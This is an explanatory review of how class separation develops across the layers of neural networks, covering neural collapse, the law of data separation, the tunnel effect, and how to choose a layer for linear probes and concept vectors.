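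Papyan and colleagues measured collapse only in the last hidden layer and only on training images, across seven image datasets and three families of convolutional networks. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the collapse on training images but did not find it on test images, for example in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. A researcher who measures separation on training images may therefore overestimate how tightly new images will cluster in the last layer. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of collapse appear before the terminal phase of training and strengthen gradually during it.

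### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, looked for a similar regularity across all layers. Their measure is

D = Tr(S_W S_B⁺),

where S_W is the within-class covariance matrix, S_B is the between-class covariance matrix and S_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of S_B, a substitute for the ordinary inverse, which usually does not exist here. D compares the spread within classes to the spread between them, but only along directions in which the class means differ. Lower values mean better separation. In trained networks, they found that

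D_l ≈ ρˡ D₀,

where D₀ is the value for the raw images, D_l is the value after l layers and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Each layer thus reduces D by about the same percentage. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, ρ was 0.818, which halves D about every 3.45 layers. If D₀ were 100, D would be 81.8 after the first layer, about 13.4 after the tenth and about 2.2 after the nineteenth, the last hidden one.

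If this law holds, D is lowest at the last hidden layer whatever property a researcher wants to read or change, so computing D doesn't help them choose a layer for stripes or a watermark. Because every layer contributes equally, He and Su conclude that a few neurons in a single layer are unlikely to explain a prediction, which counts against interpreting a network layer by layer.

The law closely fitted nine fully connected networks, with a correlation of −0.997 or stronger between the layer number and the logarithm of D. But these networks were small and trained on only 1,000 images, which He and Su shrank to 10 × 10 pixels. For each training method, they tried five or seven learning rates and kept the network that fitted the law best, so the published fits are better than a typical network's would be. Before training, D may rise with depth, and in the 20-layer network the law began to appear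 only around the hundredth of 600 passes through the data.

He and Su list several exceptions to their law. In residual networks, where connections skip over layers, the law appears only if one counts whole blocks instead of single layers, and it is weaker in ResNet18. It does not appear in the language model BERT or in their networks without batch normalisation.

A difference in scale may partly explain why D falls at a constant rate while the GDV drops late. Suppose the ratio of within-class to between-class spread falls tenfold at each step, from 100 to 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The ratio follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the between-class share of the total spread goes from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%, rising slowly at first, then rapidly, then barely at all. The GDV fixes the total spread of every coordinate, so it follows this share more closely than it follows the ratio.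 A steady fall in D could therefore look like a late, sudden improvement in the GDV.

This does not explain why the GDV sometimes worsens in early layers, and the two studies disagree about depth. Schilling and colleagues found the same curve for networks of all depths. In He and Su's networks, ρ depends on depth, and the 8-layer networks ended with lower values of D than the 20-layer ones, so layer 7 of the shorter networks was better separated than any layer of the longer ones. The studies used different datasets, measures and training, and it is unclear which difference causes the disagreement.

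### Collapse in earlier layers

*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) found some degree of neural collapse in most hidden layers of a variety of networks, typically more in deeper layers. Almost all of the reduction in within-class variance happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept widening throughout the network. The networks needed only their shallower layers to separate classes in simple datasets but their full depth for difficult ones, which agrees with the GDV curves.

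In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured NC1 as D divided by the number of classes. Once training had begun, this value decreased with depth, and it fell at every layer as training continued. In the last hidden layer on CIFAR-10, it fell from 21.3 before training to 0.034 at the end.

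A second measure gave the opposite result: by this measure, the last hidden layer became less uniform within classes during training. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto split the images of each class into two halves, calculated how strongly the neurons' activations correlated with each other within each half, and compared the results. By the end of training, the difference between the halves in that layer had grown to between 14 and 242 times its initial value. The increase was smaller but still present after a correction for neurons that had stopped responding to entire classes. One possible reason for the increase is that correlations ignore the size of the variation, so they still reflect the tiny differences that remain when a class shrinks almost to a point.

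Batch normalisation also affects class separation. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, trained two convolutional networks with and without it, a small one on MNIST and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They used the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of each class with its distance from the class it overlaps most. With batch normalisation, the classes formed purer clusters in most layers, but not in layers 11 and 12 of the VGG-16. In both networks, the number of clusters found without labels matched the number of classes only near the output. The VGG-16 networks with batch normalisation also used a learning rate ten times higher, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of batch normalisation.

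### What has been proved

Researchers observed the rise of probe accuracy, the GDV curves and the law of data separation in trained networks, but no one has proved that every classifier must show them. For the law of data separation, He and Su did prove that if a small change to the weights shifts every layer's ratio D_{l+1}/D_l by the same amount, the overall reduction in D changes least when all the ratios are equal. This result describes an advantage of equal ratios but does not explain why training produces them, and He and Su call the underlying mechanism an open question.

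Theorems about neural collapse rest on simplifying assumptions. Many use the unconstrained features model, which treats the activations as variables to optimise freely instead of computing them from the images. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) explains that theorists have extended this model to many layers and shown that, for two classes, collapse in all of those layers is the optimal solution. This means it has the lowest training objective, but a real training run may not reach it.

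Newer proofs make more realistic assumptions. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites one proof for deep ResNets and transformers with regularisation, a penalty that usually keeps weights small, and another for wide networks trained with weight decay, a common form of regularisation. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses the training process itself, but for shallow networks and "orthogonally separable" data. In such data, inputs of the same class lie at acute angles to each other and inputs of different classes lie at right or obtuse angles, which is not true of ordinary photographs.

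### Broad groups separate before fine ones

Even within one network, different groupings of the same images separate at different depths. Diego Doimo's thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, analyzed the activations of 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 classes across the layers of several networks. His clustering method uses no labels. It estimates the density of activations around each point and counts a dense region as a cluster if an area of clearly lower density surrounds it.

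In ResNet152, the early layers removed the clusters present in the raw images, and at layer 34 all the activations formed a single cluster. Two clusters, roughly animals and objects, appeared at layer 97. Clusters for individual classes emerged only from around layer 140, and by layer 152 there was about one per class. The adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the 300 classes rose abruptly, from 0.02 at layer 145 to 0.12 at layer 148 and 0.4 at layer 151.

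The accuracy of linear probes rose much more smoothly, increasing almost linearly with depth both for the 300 classes and for animals against objects. The probe for animals and objects levelled off around layer 124, while the probe for the 300 classes kept improving until after layer 151. Because a probe is trained with labels, it can divide a cloud of points that has no gaps, whereas the clustering method can detect clusters only once gaps open. So for most of the network's depth, a linear classifier could distinguish the classes increasingly well even though no class clusters had formed.

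The order was the same in a vision transformer with 24 blocks, but the change was more gradual and began earlier. The clusters started to match animals and objects at block 7 and the 300 classes at block 13. The corresponding probes levelled off around blocks 11 and 18. The index for animals and objects peaked shortly after block 7, at only about 0.11, and later declined without the two groups mixing again. Between blocks 13 and 18, more than 150 small clusters consisted almost entirely of animals or almost entirely of objects, and the adjusted Rand index penalises splitting a group into many clusters. A researcher who chose the layer with the highest index would therefore pick an early block, where about 40,000 of the 90,000 images were still in one large, mixed cluster.

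Doimo also found that a network can classify fairly well without forming class clusters. AlexNet, which picks the right label out of 1,000 for 56.5% of images, had an index of 0.05 at its output. The index was 0.33 for VGG19 and about 0.55 for the vision transformer and a standard ResNet152.

The increase in class separation towards the output depends on training the model to classify. Image GPT, which was trained without labels to generate images, grouped similar images best in its middle layers. Around layer 20, about 35% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its class. By the last layer, that share had dropped to zero.

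## What information is lost or kept as classes separate?

A network trained on class labels isn't trained to distinguish one zebra from another. As training draws the activations of a class together, differences in pose, background or watermarks within that class shrink. The layer with the best class separation may therefore be a poor place to read these properties. But a layer can shrink a difference without erasing it, and measures of class separation hardly distinguish the two cases.

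Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is 0 for dogs and 10 for horses. The second is +1 for animals in a striped coat, which half of each class wear, and −1 for the rest. With many images per class, the mean silhouette of the two classes is about 0.90. If the next layer divides the second coordinate by 100, the silhouette rises to 0.999, and a linear probe can still detect the coats perfectly by using a weight 100 times larger. If the next layer instead sets the second coordinate to zero, the silhouette is 1 and no later layer can recover the coats. The silhouette therefore differs by just 0.001 between a layer that keeps all the information about coats and one that removes it.

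### Compression after the classes are separable

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) looked for the depth at which image classifiers finish making their classes linearly separable. They trained fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets on small images and fitted a linear probe at each layer. The probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7 in a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, and by layer 20 in a 34-layer ResNet. They called the layers after that point the tunnel.

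In the VGG's tunnel, probe accuracy hardly changed, but each class contracted and the class centres moved apart. The activations also spread along fewer directions. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions whose variance exceeded a thousandth of the largest, and the count fell to roughly ten, the number of classes.

To test whether this compression discards useful information, the researchers took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100, which the networks had not learned. In most experiments, probe accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell. A measure that rewards classes for being compact and far apart would score highest at the end of the tunnel, where the new classes were hardest to read. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels. Adding layers to a fully connected network also lengthened the tunnel, but it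 still began at about layer 4.

These networks were small by current standards and had seen only images of 32 × 32 pixels. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, therefore trained 64 networks under varied conditions and fitted 8,604 probes, both for the networks' own classes and for those of eight other datasets. For each other dataset they computed

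r = 100 × a_p / a_m,

where a_m is the probe accuracy at the best layer and a_p is the accuracy at the last hidden layer. If r is 100, the last hidden layer is as good as any. Averaged over the eight datasets, r was below 80 in 39 of the networks and at least 95 in only four. These counts do not estimate how common tunnels are in practice, because Harun and colleagues chose the conditions in order to compare them. The comparisons themselves are more useful:

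| Change | Average r before | Average r after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips to the training images | 64% | 78% |
| Removing the first two pooling steps from VGGs trained on small images | 65% | 84% |
| Deepening a VGG from 11 to 17 layers | 89% | 69% |

The number of training classes influenced r the most. With the number of images fixed at 10,000, networks trained on 100 classes had much weaker tunnels than networks trained on 10. A plausible reason is that a network with more classes must keep more distinctions to do its own task.

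Every network trained on CIFAR had a tunnel. Harun and colleagues also tested eight widely used networks pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, with or without labels. The two ResNet-50s had only weak tunnels, and most of the others had none. Only three of the eight had learned from labels, and one of those was a ResNet-50, so the result is less reassuring about large classifiers than about large pretrained networks in general.

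Probe accuracy on a network's own classes does not show where accuracy on other datasets starts to fall. In a 17-layer VGG trained on small images, accuracy on other datasets fell from layer 9 onward, but the probe for the network's own classes reached 95% of its final accuracy only at layer 14. A researcher who used that threshold to find the last layer before the decline would choose one about five layers too late.

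### Reading new categories from a pretrained model

How much information a late layer loses depends on how the new categories relate to what the model learned. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) introduced LOES, a method that chooses layers of a pretrained model for a new task. It scores each layer by the error of a linear probe, plus a penalty if the activations vary mostly along a few directions. When selecting several layers, it also favours layers that complement those already chosen.

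One task was to sort short requests by topic. On ModernBERT, a language model with 22 layers, a probe on layer 3 reached 92.50%, compared with 81.37% for the last layer. On the older BERT-base, LOES chose layer 7, which reached 96.08%, slightly below the last layer's 96.67%. Both models had learned to fill in missing words but not to classify topics. The ModernBERT result is therefore evidence that a last layer can specialise in its training task, but we can learn little from it about the collapse of classes.

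The same study provides closer evidence from DeiT, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet classes, which include more than a hundred dog breeds but only a few types of car. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of breeds drawn from ImageNet, the last layer reached 93.72% and a combination of three layers chosen by LOES reached 93.47%. On Stanford Cars, which requires identifying the exact model of car, the last layer reached only 38.88%, while the LOES combination reached 57.98%. For cars, LOES chose layers 7, 8 and 9; the last layer is layer 11.

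Three layers give a classifier more numbers than one, so the gain on cars may not come entirely from depth. Results from DINOv2, a model trained without labels, suggest that the extra numbers alone have a small effect. Combining its last three layers raised accuracy on cars from 49.4% to 50.1%, whereas the three layers chosen by LOES reached 60.1%.

### The same classes under different conditions

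Late layers can also be a worse choice for the network's own classes under distribution shift, when new images differ systematically from the training images. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this by freezing publicly available ResNets and vision transformers, training a linear classifier on each layer, and comparing the best intermediate layer with the last hidden layer.

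Three of their datasets contain spurious cues. In Waterbirds, for example, water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. Uselis and Oh scored each classifier by its accuracy on the group it handled worst, such as blond men in the celebrity photographs of CelebA. When they trained the classifiers only on the original, biased data, the gains were large:

| Dataset | Network | Last hidden layer | Best intermediate layer |
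|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet50 | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | ResNet50 | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | ResNet18 | 20.8% | 46.0% |

The gains were smaller for other kinds of shift. They averaged 2 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 images with noise or other distortions, and ranged from about 0.3 to 2 points on four altered versions of ImageNet. The best layer differed between datasets, and Uselis and Oh needed labelled images from the shifted data to find it, even when they trained the classifiers without such images.

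A low score at the last hidden layer could mean that the layer lacks the necessary information, or that a classifier trained on biased images fails to use it. Uselis and Oh also trained classifiers on shifted data, which helps to separate these explanations. On Waterbirds, the gap then almost disappeared, with worst-group accuracy of 93.9% at the last hidden layer and 94.0% at the layer before it. The last hidden layer had evidently kept the information needed to recognise birds against any background, but the classifier trained on biased images had not learned to use it.

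On other datasets, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet stayed ahead of the last hidden layer even with plentiful shifted training data. It led by 16.8 points on digits with misleading colours and by 6.3 on both distorted CIFAR-10 images and MultiCelebA. The last hidden layer seems to have lost something that a linear classifier could use in the earlier layer. Vision transformers showed little sign of this. Their intermediate layers were ahead by 1.1 points on the coloured digits and 1.3 on distorted CIFAR-10, and behind by 0.2 on distorted CIFAR-100.

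To explain the pattern, Uselis and Oh compared training and test images of the same group, for example blond men, at each layer. Their sensitivity score is

sensitivity = |1 − d(training, test) / d(training, training)|,

where d is the mean squared distance between activations. A score of 0 means that test images lie as far from the training images as those lie from each other. In CelebA and MultiCelebA, the score for minority groups was much higher at the last hidden layer than at intermediate ones. Uselis and Oh suspect that the network has memorised its few minority training images. Neural collapse that is limited to the training images would also raise the score, because it shrinks the denominator while the test images stay spread out.

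### Differences that survive inside a class

A class often contains visibly different kinds of image, and networks tend to keep these kinds apart even without labels for them. In *Intraclass clustering*, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021) trained ResNets on CIFAR-100 using only the labels for its 20 broad classes. Each broad class has five subclasses. For example, "flowers" contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips.

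Two of their measures use those labels afterwards. One is the silhouette of the subclasses within a broad class. The other measures how well single neurons distinguish one subclass from the rest of its class:

selectivity = (μ_sub − μ_rest) / (σ_sub + σ_rest),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's value before the ReLU, for the subclass and for the other images of the broad class. Two further measures need no subclass labels and compare the variation within a class to the variation across the whole dataset, for single neurons and for whole layers.

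Averaged over 64 networks, all four measures tended to increase with depth, but the two based on variation fell sharply in the penultimate layer while the two based on subclasses did not. The difference follows from the formulas. If all flowers move towards their common centre by the same factor, the class varies less relative to the dataset, but a rose is still closer to other roses than to tulips. So subclasses can remain just as distinct relative to each other in the layer where the broad classes contract most.

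Despite this result, some subclasses may be hard to read. For each layer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer used only the five most selective neurons per subclass, and few subclasses reached high selectivity. One neuron came to detect rockets almost as if trained to, but neurons for the typical subclass were much less selective. Across more than 500 trained models, those with higher scores on these measures also tended to classify new images better, which suggests that the surviving differences are useful and not merely leftovers from the input.

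In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), Yang, Steinhardt and Hu tested whether such structure survives neural collapse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. By the usual measures, the last hidden layer collapsed into five clusters. They then used t-SNE and k-means to split each cluster in two, without the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the layer's activations to predict the resulting ten groups.

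That classifier assigned more than 93% of test images to the correct original class, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. This accuracy confirms that the clusters were real and not artifacts of t-SNE, which can produce misleading ones. The original classes also remained visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. Yang and colleagues proved a related result for a network with one hidden layer and idealised data. Under certain conditions, if two well-separated clusters of inputs share a label, their activations still form two separate clusters after training.

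The pairs in this experiment were easy to tell apart, since airplanes look nothing like dogs. When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the natural broad classes of CIFAR-100, similar subclasses mixed. Bicycles overlapped with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, though buses and trains stayed apart from bicycles and motorcycles. Grouping the same 100 classes at random gave much clearer subclusters. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) reports the same contrast on subsets of ImageNet, where subclasses formed much better clusters when the classes combined unrelated subclasses than when they were natural categories. Subclasses also clustered less well in vision transformers than in ResNets, and the layer where they clustered best depended on the type of normalisation.

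Architecture also matters, since Yang and colleagues found the hidden structure in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGGs. Masarczyk and colleagues found long tunnels in VGGs, among other networks, so the same stronger compression may explain both results. The ResNet findings are compatible with a fall in the number of directions, because Masarczyk and colleagues did not count directions with less than a thousandth of the largest variance, and a probe can still use those directions.

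### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

For some purposes, the most compressed layer is best. A classifier in use will receive images that belong to none of its classes, and a common safeguard is to reject any image whose highest class probability is low. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested which layers help decide whether to reject an image. They studied seven kinds of vision model, including supervised vision transformers and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using ImageNet as the familiar data and four other image collections as the unfamiliar data.

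For most models, the final layer was the most reliable single layer. Some intermediate layers did better in isolated cases, such as layer 3 of DINOv2 on one measure, but the improvements were small and inconsistent. Averaging the scores of several layers, always including the final one, gave larger gains. For one version of CLIP, this reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar from 45.6% to 29.0%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. For another version, the share fell from 42.3% to 30.7% on average, but it rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on one of the four collections. Averaging barely changed the results for supervised vision transformers.

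A difference in testing may explain why this result seems to contradict the advantage of intermediate layers under distribution shift. Uselis and Oh trained a new classifier for each layer, while Meza De la Jara and colleagues applied the model's own final classification or projection step to every layer without any training. That step had learned to work with the final layer, which put earlier layers at a disadvantage, so their weak scores do not show that they contain less information about whether an image is familiar.

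Collapse may also help with detecting unfamiliar images, because an image that falls between tight class clusters is easy to notice. The results in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) are consistent with this. The paper compares the encoder of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes with the more collapsed projector that follows it. The projector was better for detecting unfamiliar images, with an average error of 69.5% across eight other datasets, compared with 90.6% for the encoder. It was worse for classifying the images in those datasets, with an error of 84.4%, compared with 57.4% for the encoder.

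### What class separation implies about other properties

Only complete collapse, where all images of a class, including new ones, have exactly the same activation, would put a firm limit on what a probe can read. The probe would then have to give the same output for every image in a class. Suppose 95% of zebra photographs show visible stripes and 30% of dog photographs show a striped coat. The best possible probe for stripes would output "yes" for every zebra and "no" for every dog, and it would be right for 95% of the zebras and 70% of the dogs. It could therefore look accurate overall without detecting stripes.

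Real layers do not reach this limit, especially on new images, and a class separation score sets no such bound for a layer that falls short of it. The remaining differences within a class may be tiny and still allow a perfect probe, as in the example of the coats, where the coordinate shrank a hundredfold. In practice, probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which makes very small differences harder to use. Standardising the activations first does not always help. If a coordinate also separates the classes, its overall spread is large, so dividing by that spread leaves the differences within each class small.

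Poor class separation also does not imply that a layer is rich in other readable properties. An early layer may contain everything needed to recognise a striped coat, but in a form that no flat boundary can pick out. Layers cannot add information, so if a probe can read a property from new images at a late layer, that information was already present in every earlier layer it passed through. A failed probe at a late layer does not show whether earlier layers contain the property.

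To find out which within-class differences remain, a researcher needs labels for the property that differs and, ideally, the single-class comparison that Delzer and Bender recommend for CAVs.

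## Which layer should be probed for a concept other than the class?

Researchers who have labels for a concept can train a probe for it at every layer. Many instead start with a rule of thumb, probing early layers for simple concepts such as colour and texture, and late layers for object parts. This rule roughly describes where a network first computes a feature, but it is a weaker guide to where a linear probe for that feature works best, because later layers can make simple concepts easier to read too.

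### Are simple concepts easiest to read early?

Work that reconstructs images from activations gives the rule some support. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) summarises this work as showing that shallow layers preserve photographic detail, while deeper layers preserve content that depends less on the exact picture. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues compared factual, emotional and inferential tasks in language models and concluded that models typically acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers.

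Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, trained linear probes for people's heads, torsos and legs at seven or ten layers of six convolutional networks. Three of the networks were object detectors, which locate objects in a picture. The probes generally separated these body parts worst in shallow layers, as the rule predicts.

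The results fit the rule less well in the other three networks, which were ImageNet classifiers. The concepts were stripes, zigzags and dots, which are patterns rather than object parts. The table gives the mean F1 score of probes on pooled activations, from the shallowest tested layer to the deepest.

| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.668 | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.910 | 0.944 | 0.983 | 0.960 |
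| SqueezeNet | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.863 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.968 |
| EfficientNet | 0.377 | 0.628 | 0.810 | 0.922 | 0.954 | 0.986 | 0.978 |

In all three networks, the probes scored best at the sixth or seventh layer. Mikriukov and colleagues had assumed the rule and did not test the very shallowest layers. Each probe also had to tell one pattern from the other two, which is harder than telling stripes from unrelated photographs. That may be why depth mattered so much.

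In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), a study of an image model that recognises individual animals, probes for an animal's sex worked best in the second half of the network. The type of probe also made a large difference. Logistic regression and a support vector machine, which both fit a flat boundary, gave nearly identical results, but the mean-difference direction reached an AUC of only 0.77 at its best layer.

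### Concepts spread over several clusters

A linear probe can fail at a layer even if examples with and without the concept occupy different regions there. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Flat boundaries may separate the four classes in its last layer even if no flat boundary separates striped animals from plain ones. If the four classes sat at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras, no straight line could separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows.

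Their method therefore describes a concept as a region of the layer's space, which may consist of several separate pieces. For any activation a, they define the concept density as

ρ(a) = mean of κ(a, h(x)) over images with the concept − mean of κ(a, h(x)) over images without it.

The kernel κ grows as two activations get closer. Where ρ is positive, examples of the concept predominate nearby. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the same kernel in a support vector classifier, which keeps only some of the examples, to avoid comparing each new image with all of them. The part of the space that this classifier labels positive is the concept activation region (CAR).

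Crabbé and van der Schaar compared two ways of detecting a concept, regions and flat boundaries (linear probes), in networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of bird. For each concept, they fitted both on 200 examples with it and 200 without it, and tested them on 100 new examples. Regions were considerably more accurate, especially in the deepest layers, and their accuracy tended to rise with depth. They attribute the growing gap to the shallow layers of these networks having more coordinates, which makes it easier to fit a flat boundary. A sweep with linear probes can therefore underrate a deep layer where the concept forms clear but scattered clusters.

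The choice of concepts can also explain the increase with depth. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that follow unambiguously from the class, such as whether a digit contains a loop. If a layer separates the digits well, any probe flexible enough to group them can read such a concept from that layer. We therefore can't use the result to decide where to read a watermark, which can be present or absent within the same class.

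Complete neural collapse would also rule out the square arrangement. With four classes, the class means would form a regular tetrahedron, and a flat boundary can separate any two corners of a tetrahedron from the other two. More generally, when all classes have collapsed in this way, a linear probe can read any grouping of them, including meaningless ones.

Regions can also describe how a concept relates to a class, through the share of the class's images that fall inside the concept's region. In the second-to-last layer of the bird classifier, this share had a correlation of 0.86 with the true share of images showing the concept, compared with 0.52 for TCAV scores. The comparison gives regions an advantage, because TCAV measures how a class score responds to a concept, not how often the concept occurs.

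### Scoring layers for a particular concept

Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *Concept Probing*, propose a method that automatically chooses the layer to probe for each concept, based on how informative the layer's activations are about the concept and how regular they are with respect to it. They validated the method in experiments on several networks and datasets.

Informativeness alone is not a good basis for choosing a layer, because layers cannot add information. Without some requirement about how the information is arranged, there would be no reason to search beyond the raw image. Ribeiro and colleagues discuss informativeness in a companion paper, *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (2025), where they treat a probe's accuracy as an estimate of the mutual information between activations and concept, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

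Mikriukov and colleagues add a different requirement, that repeated training should yield similar concept vectors. They trained each probe 15 times with different starting conditions and computed

stability = mean F1 score × mean cosine similarity between the resulting vectors.

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In ResNet50, the sixth layer had the highest F1 score, 0.983, but its vectors had a mean similarity of 0.882, giving a stability of about 0.87. The fifth layer had a lower F1 score, 0.944, but its higher mean similarity, 0.953, gave it a stability of 0.90. When activations were flattened instead of pooled, the fourth layer was the most stable.

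Multiplying the two numbers is a convention, and which one matters more depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to detect stripes can choose the sixth layer, but there is more reason to choose the fifth for work that uses the vector itself, such as comparing concepts or editing activations. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 example images per concept because more examples made the vectors more stable.

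Other criteria select the layer where a concept forms. Many networks have residual connections, which carry earlier activations forward, so a probe may succeed at a late layer only because the network has kept something it computed much earlier. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a study of language models, therefore selects the layer where the average probe score of positive examples rises most steeply. That layer is a sensible choice for tracing how a model constructs a concept, but a later layer that retains the concept may work as well or better for reading it.

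### Why concept vectors differ between layers

A concept vector v trained at layer l and another, v′, trained at the next layer may affect the class scores differently, even if both detect the concept perfectly. Adding a small multiple of v at layer l changes the next layer's activation in the direction J(x)v, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's activation with respect to layer l's, for image x. The two vectors are certain to have matching effects only if v′ = J(x)v for every image. J(x) usually varies between images, so usually no single v′ can meet this condition.

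For example, suppose a layer has one coordinate, a, the next layer computes ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a), and the concept raises a by 1. For an image with a = 3, the next layer changes from (3, 0) to (4, 0), a step of (1, 0). For an image with a = −3, it changes from (0, 3) to (0, 2), a step of (0, −1). No single vector at the second layer can represent the change for both images.

Training noise can also cause differences between layers. In the first tested layer of the object detector YOLOv5, vectors from repeated training on flattened activations had a mean cosine similarity of 0.346 (an angle of about 70 degrees). With pooling, the similarity was 0.977 (about 12 degrees). When vectors from the same layer differ by 70 degrees, a difference between layers is hard to interpret. The differences between layers that Nicolson and colleagues found, for example over stripes and tigers, could have either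 cause. Two conflicting scores can also both be correct, because they describe different edits.

The global concept activation vector (GCAV), a method from 2025, merges a concept's vectors from all layers into one. Each layer has an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, which converts that layer's concept vectors to a common length. Further training makes the converted vectors for the same concept similar across layers. An attention-based network then combines them into one global vector, and a decoder for each layer converts it back into a vector for that layer, so that researchers can compute TCAV scores there.

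GCAV makes TCAV scores more consistent across layers. For the concept "human" and the class "groom", their standard deviation fell from 0.175 to 0.056. But the training objective penalises variation between layers, so the smaller spread is not evidence that the merged vector represents the concept more accurately. Another term in the objective keeps the merged vector close to the original ones. Without this term, the scores drifted to about 0.5 at every layer and were no longer meaningful. A merged vector may be convenient for a summary, but it can hide real differences between layers that matter when choosing one.

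### Several peaks for one concept

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, May 2026, substantially revised in August) challenges the assumption that a concept's separation in a language model has one clear peak, and so one best layer. Henry measured the separation of seven concepts, including negation, causation and credibility, at each layer of 35 models, using 250 pairs of contrasting texts per concept. He then located the peaks and divided each network at the lowest point between neighbouring peaks. He calls each resulting segment a concept allocation zone.

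On average, a concept had 2.2 zones per model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the separation of texts by temporal order peaked at layer 4 and again at layer 12. In GPT-2-XL, negation had two almost equally strong peaks, at layers 13 and 19, so a small change in the data could change which one a researcher picks. The mean-difference directions at the shallow and deep peaks also differed. Across 34 cases with several peaks, their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. Henry could not determine whether these are two distinct representations or one direction that rotates gradually.

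The evidence that there are multiple peaks is better than the evidence that the zones are meaningful units. The zones cover every layer by construction, and their number depends on how small a bump counts as a peak. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 0.5% of the highest value raised the count in GPT-2-XL from 7 to 10 across the seven concepts. The first version of the paper reported an average of 3.4 zones, which dropped to 2.2 when Henry recomputed it on a rebuilt dataset.

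Henry had published seven predictions before running the full analysis, and the revised paper confirms none of them. One, similar to the rule about simple and complex concepts, was that different models would form the concepts in a similar order. The median rank correlation with the average order was 0.05, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same order. When Henry used each concept's highest peak instead of its highest-scoring zone, the correlation rose to 0.43, and a companion analysis of 17 concepts found 0.40. So models may tend moderately towards a common order, but the result depends heavily on how one defines the main layer.

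The best layer also depends on the examples. A single language model wrote all the texts for the original seven concepts. In a check on four models, Henry also used texts from 14 different generators, and the peaks moved by a median of about 9% of the network's depth, or four to five layers in a 48-layer model. Some pairs did not represent the intended concept. The "moral valence" pairs contrasted opposite moral judgements instead of texts with and without one, and human raters found none of the ten pairs they checked to be clean. A probe can separate such pairs perfectly, so high separation does not show that the pairs represent the intended concept.

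There is even weaker evidence that the peaks affect how the models work. Henry removed the mean-difference direction and measured how much the separation fell, but he had defined separation by that same difference, so some of the fall was guaranteed. In a small test of the models' next-word predictions, removing the direction at a peak had no more effect than removing it at comparable layers elsewhere.

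In his companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), Henry warns that a probe's best layer may only be the one where the contrasting texts differ most in their surface wording. He proposes reading a concept just after a zone ends, where its direction should have settled. Probes at that layer were more precise than probes at the peak layer in 341 of 493 cases. But they were more precise than probes at control layers of similar depth in only 263 cases, which is not significantly better than chance. The improvement seems to come from reading deeper, so it provides little support for the idea that directions settle after a zone ends.

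### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also score well by learning something that the layer doesn't represent as a concept. John Hewitt and Percy Liang raised this objection for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label, since they have no linguistic meaning. They then defined

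selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

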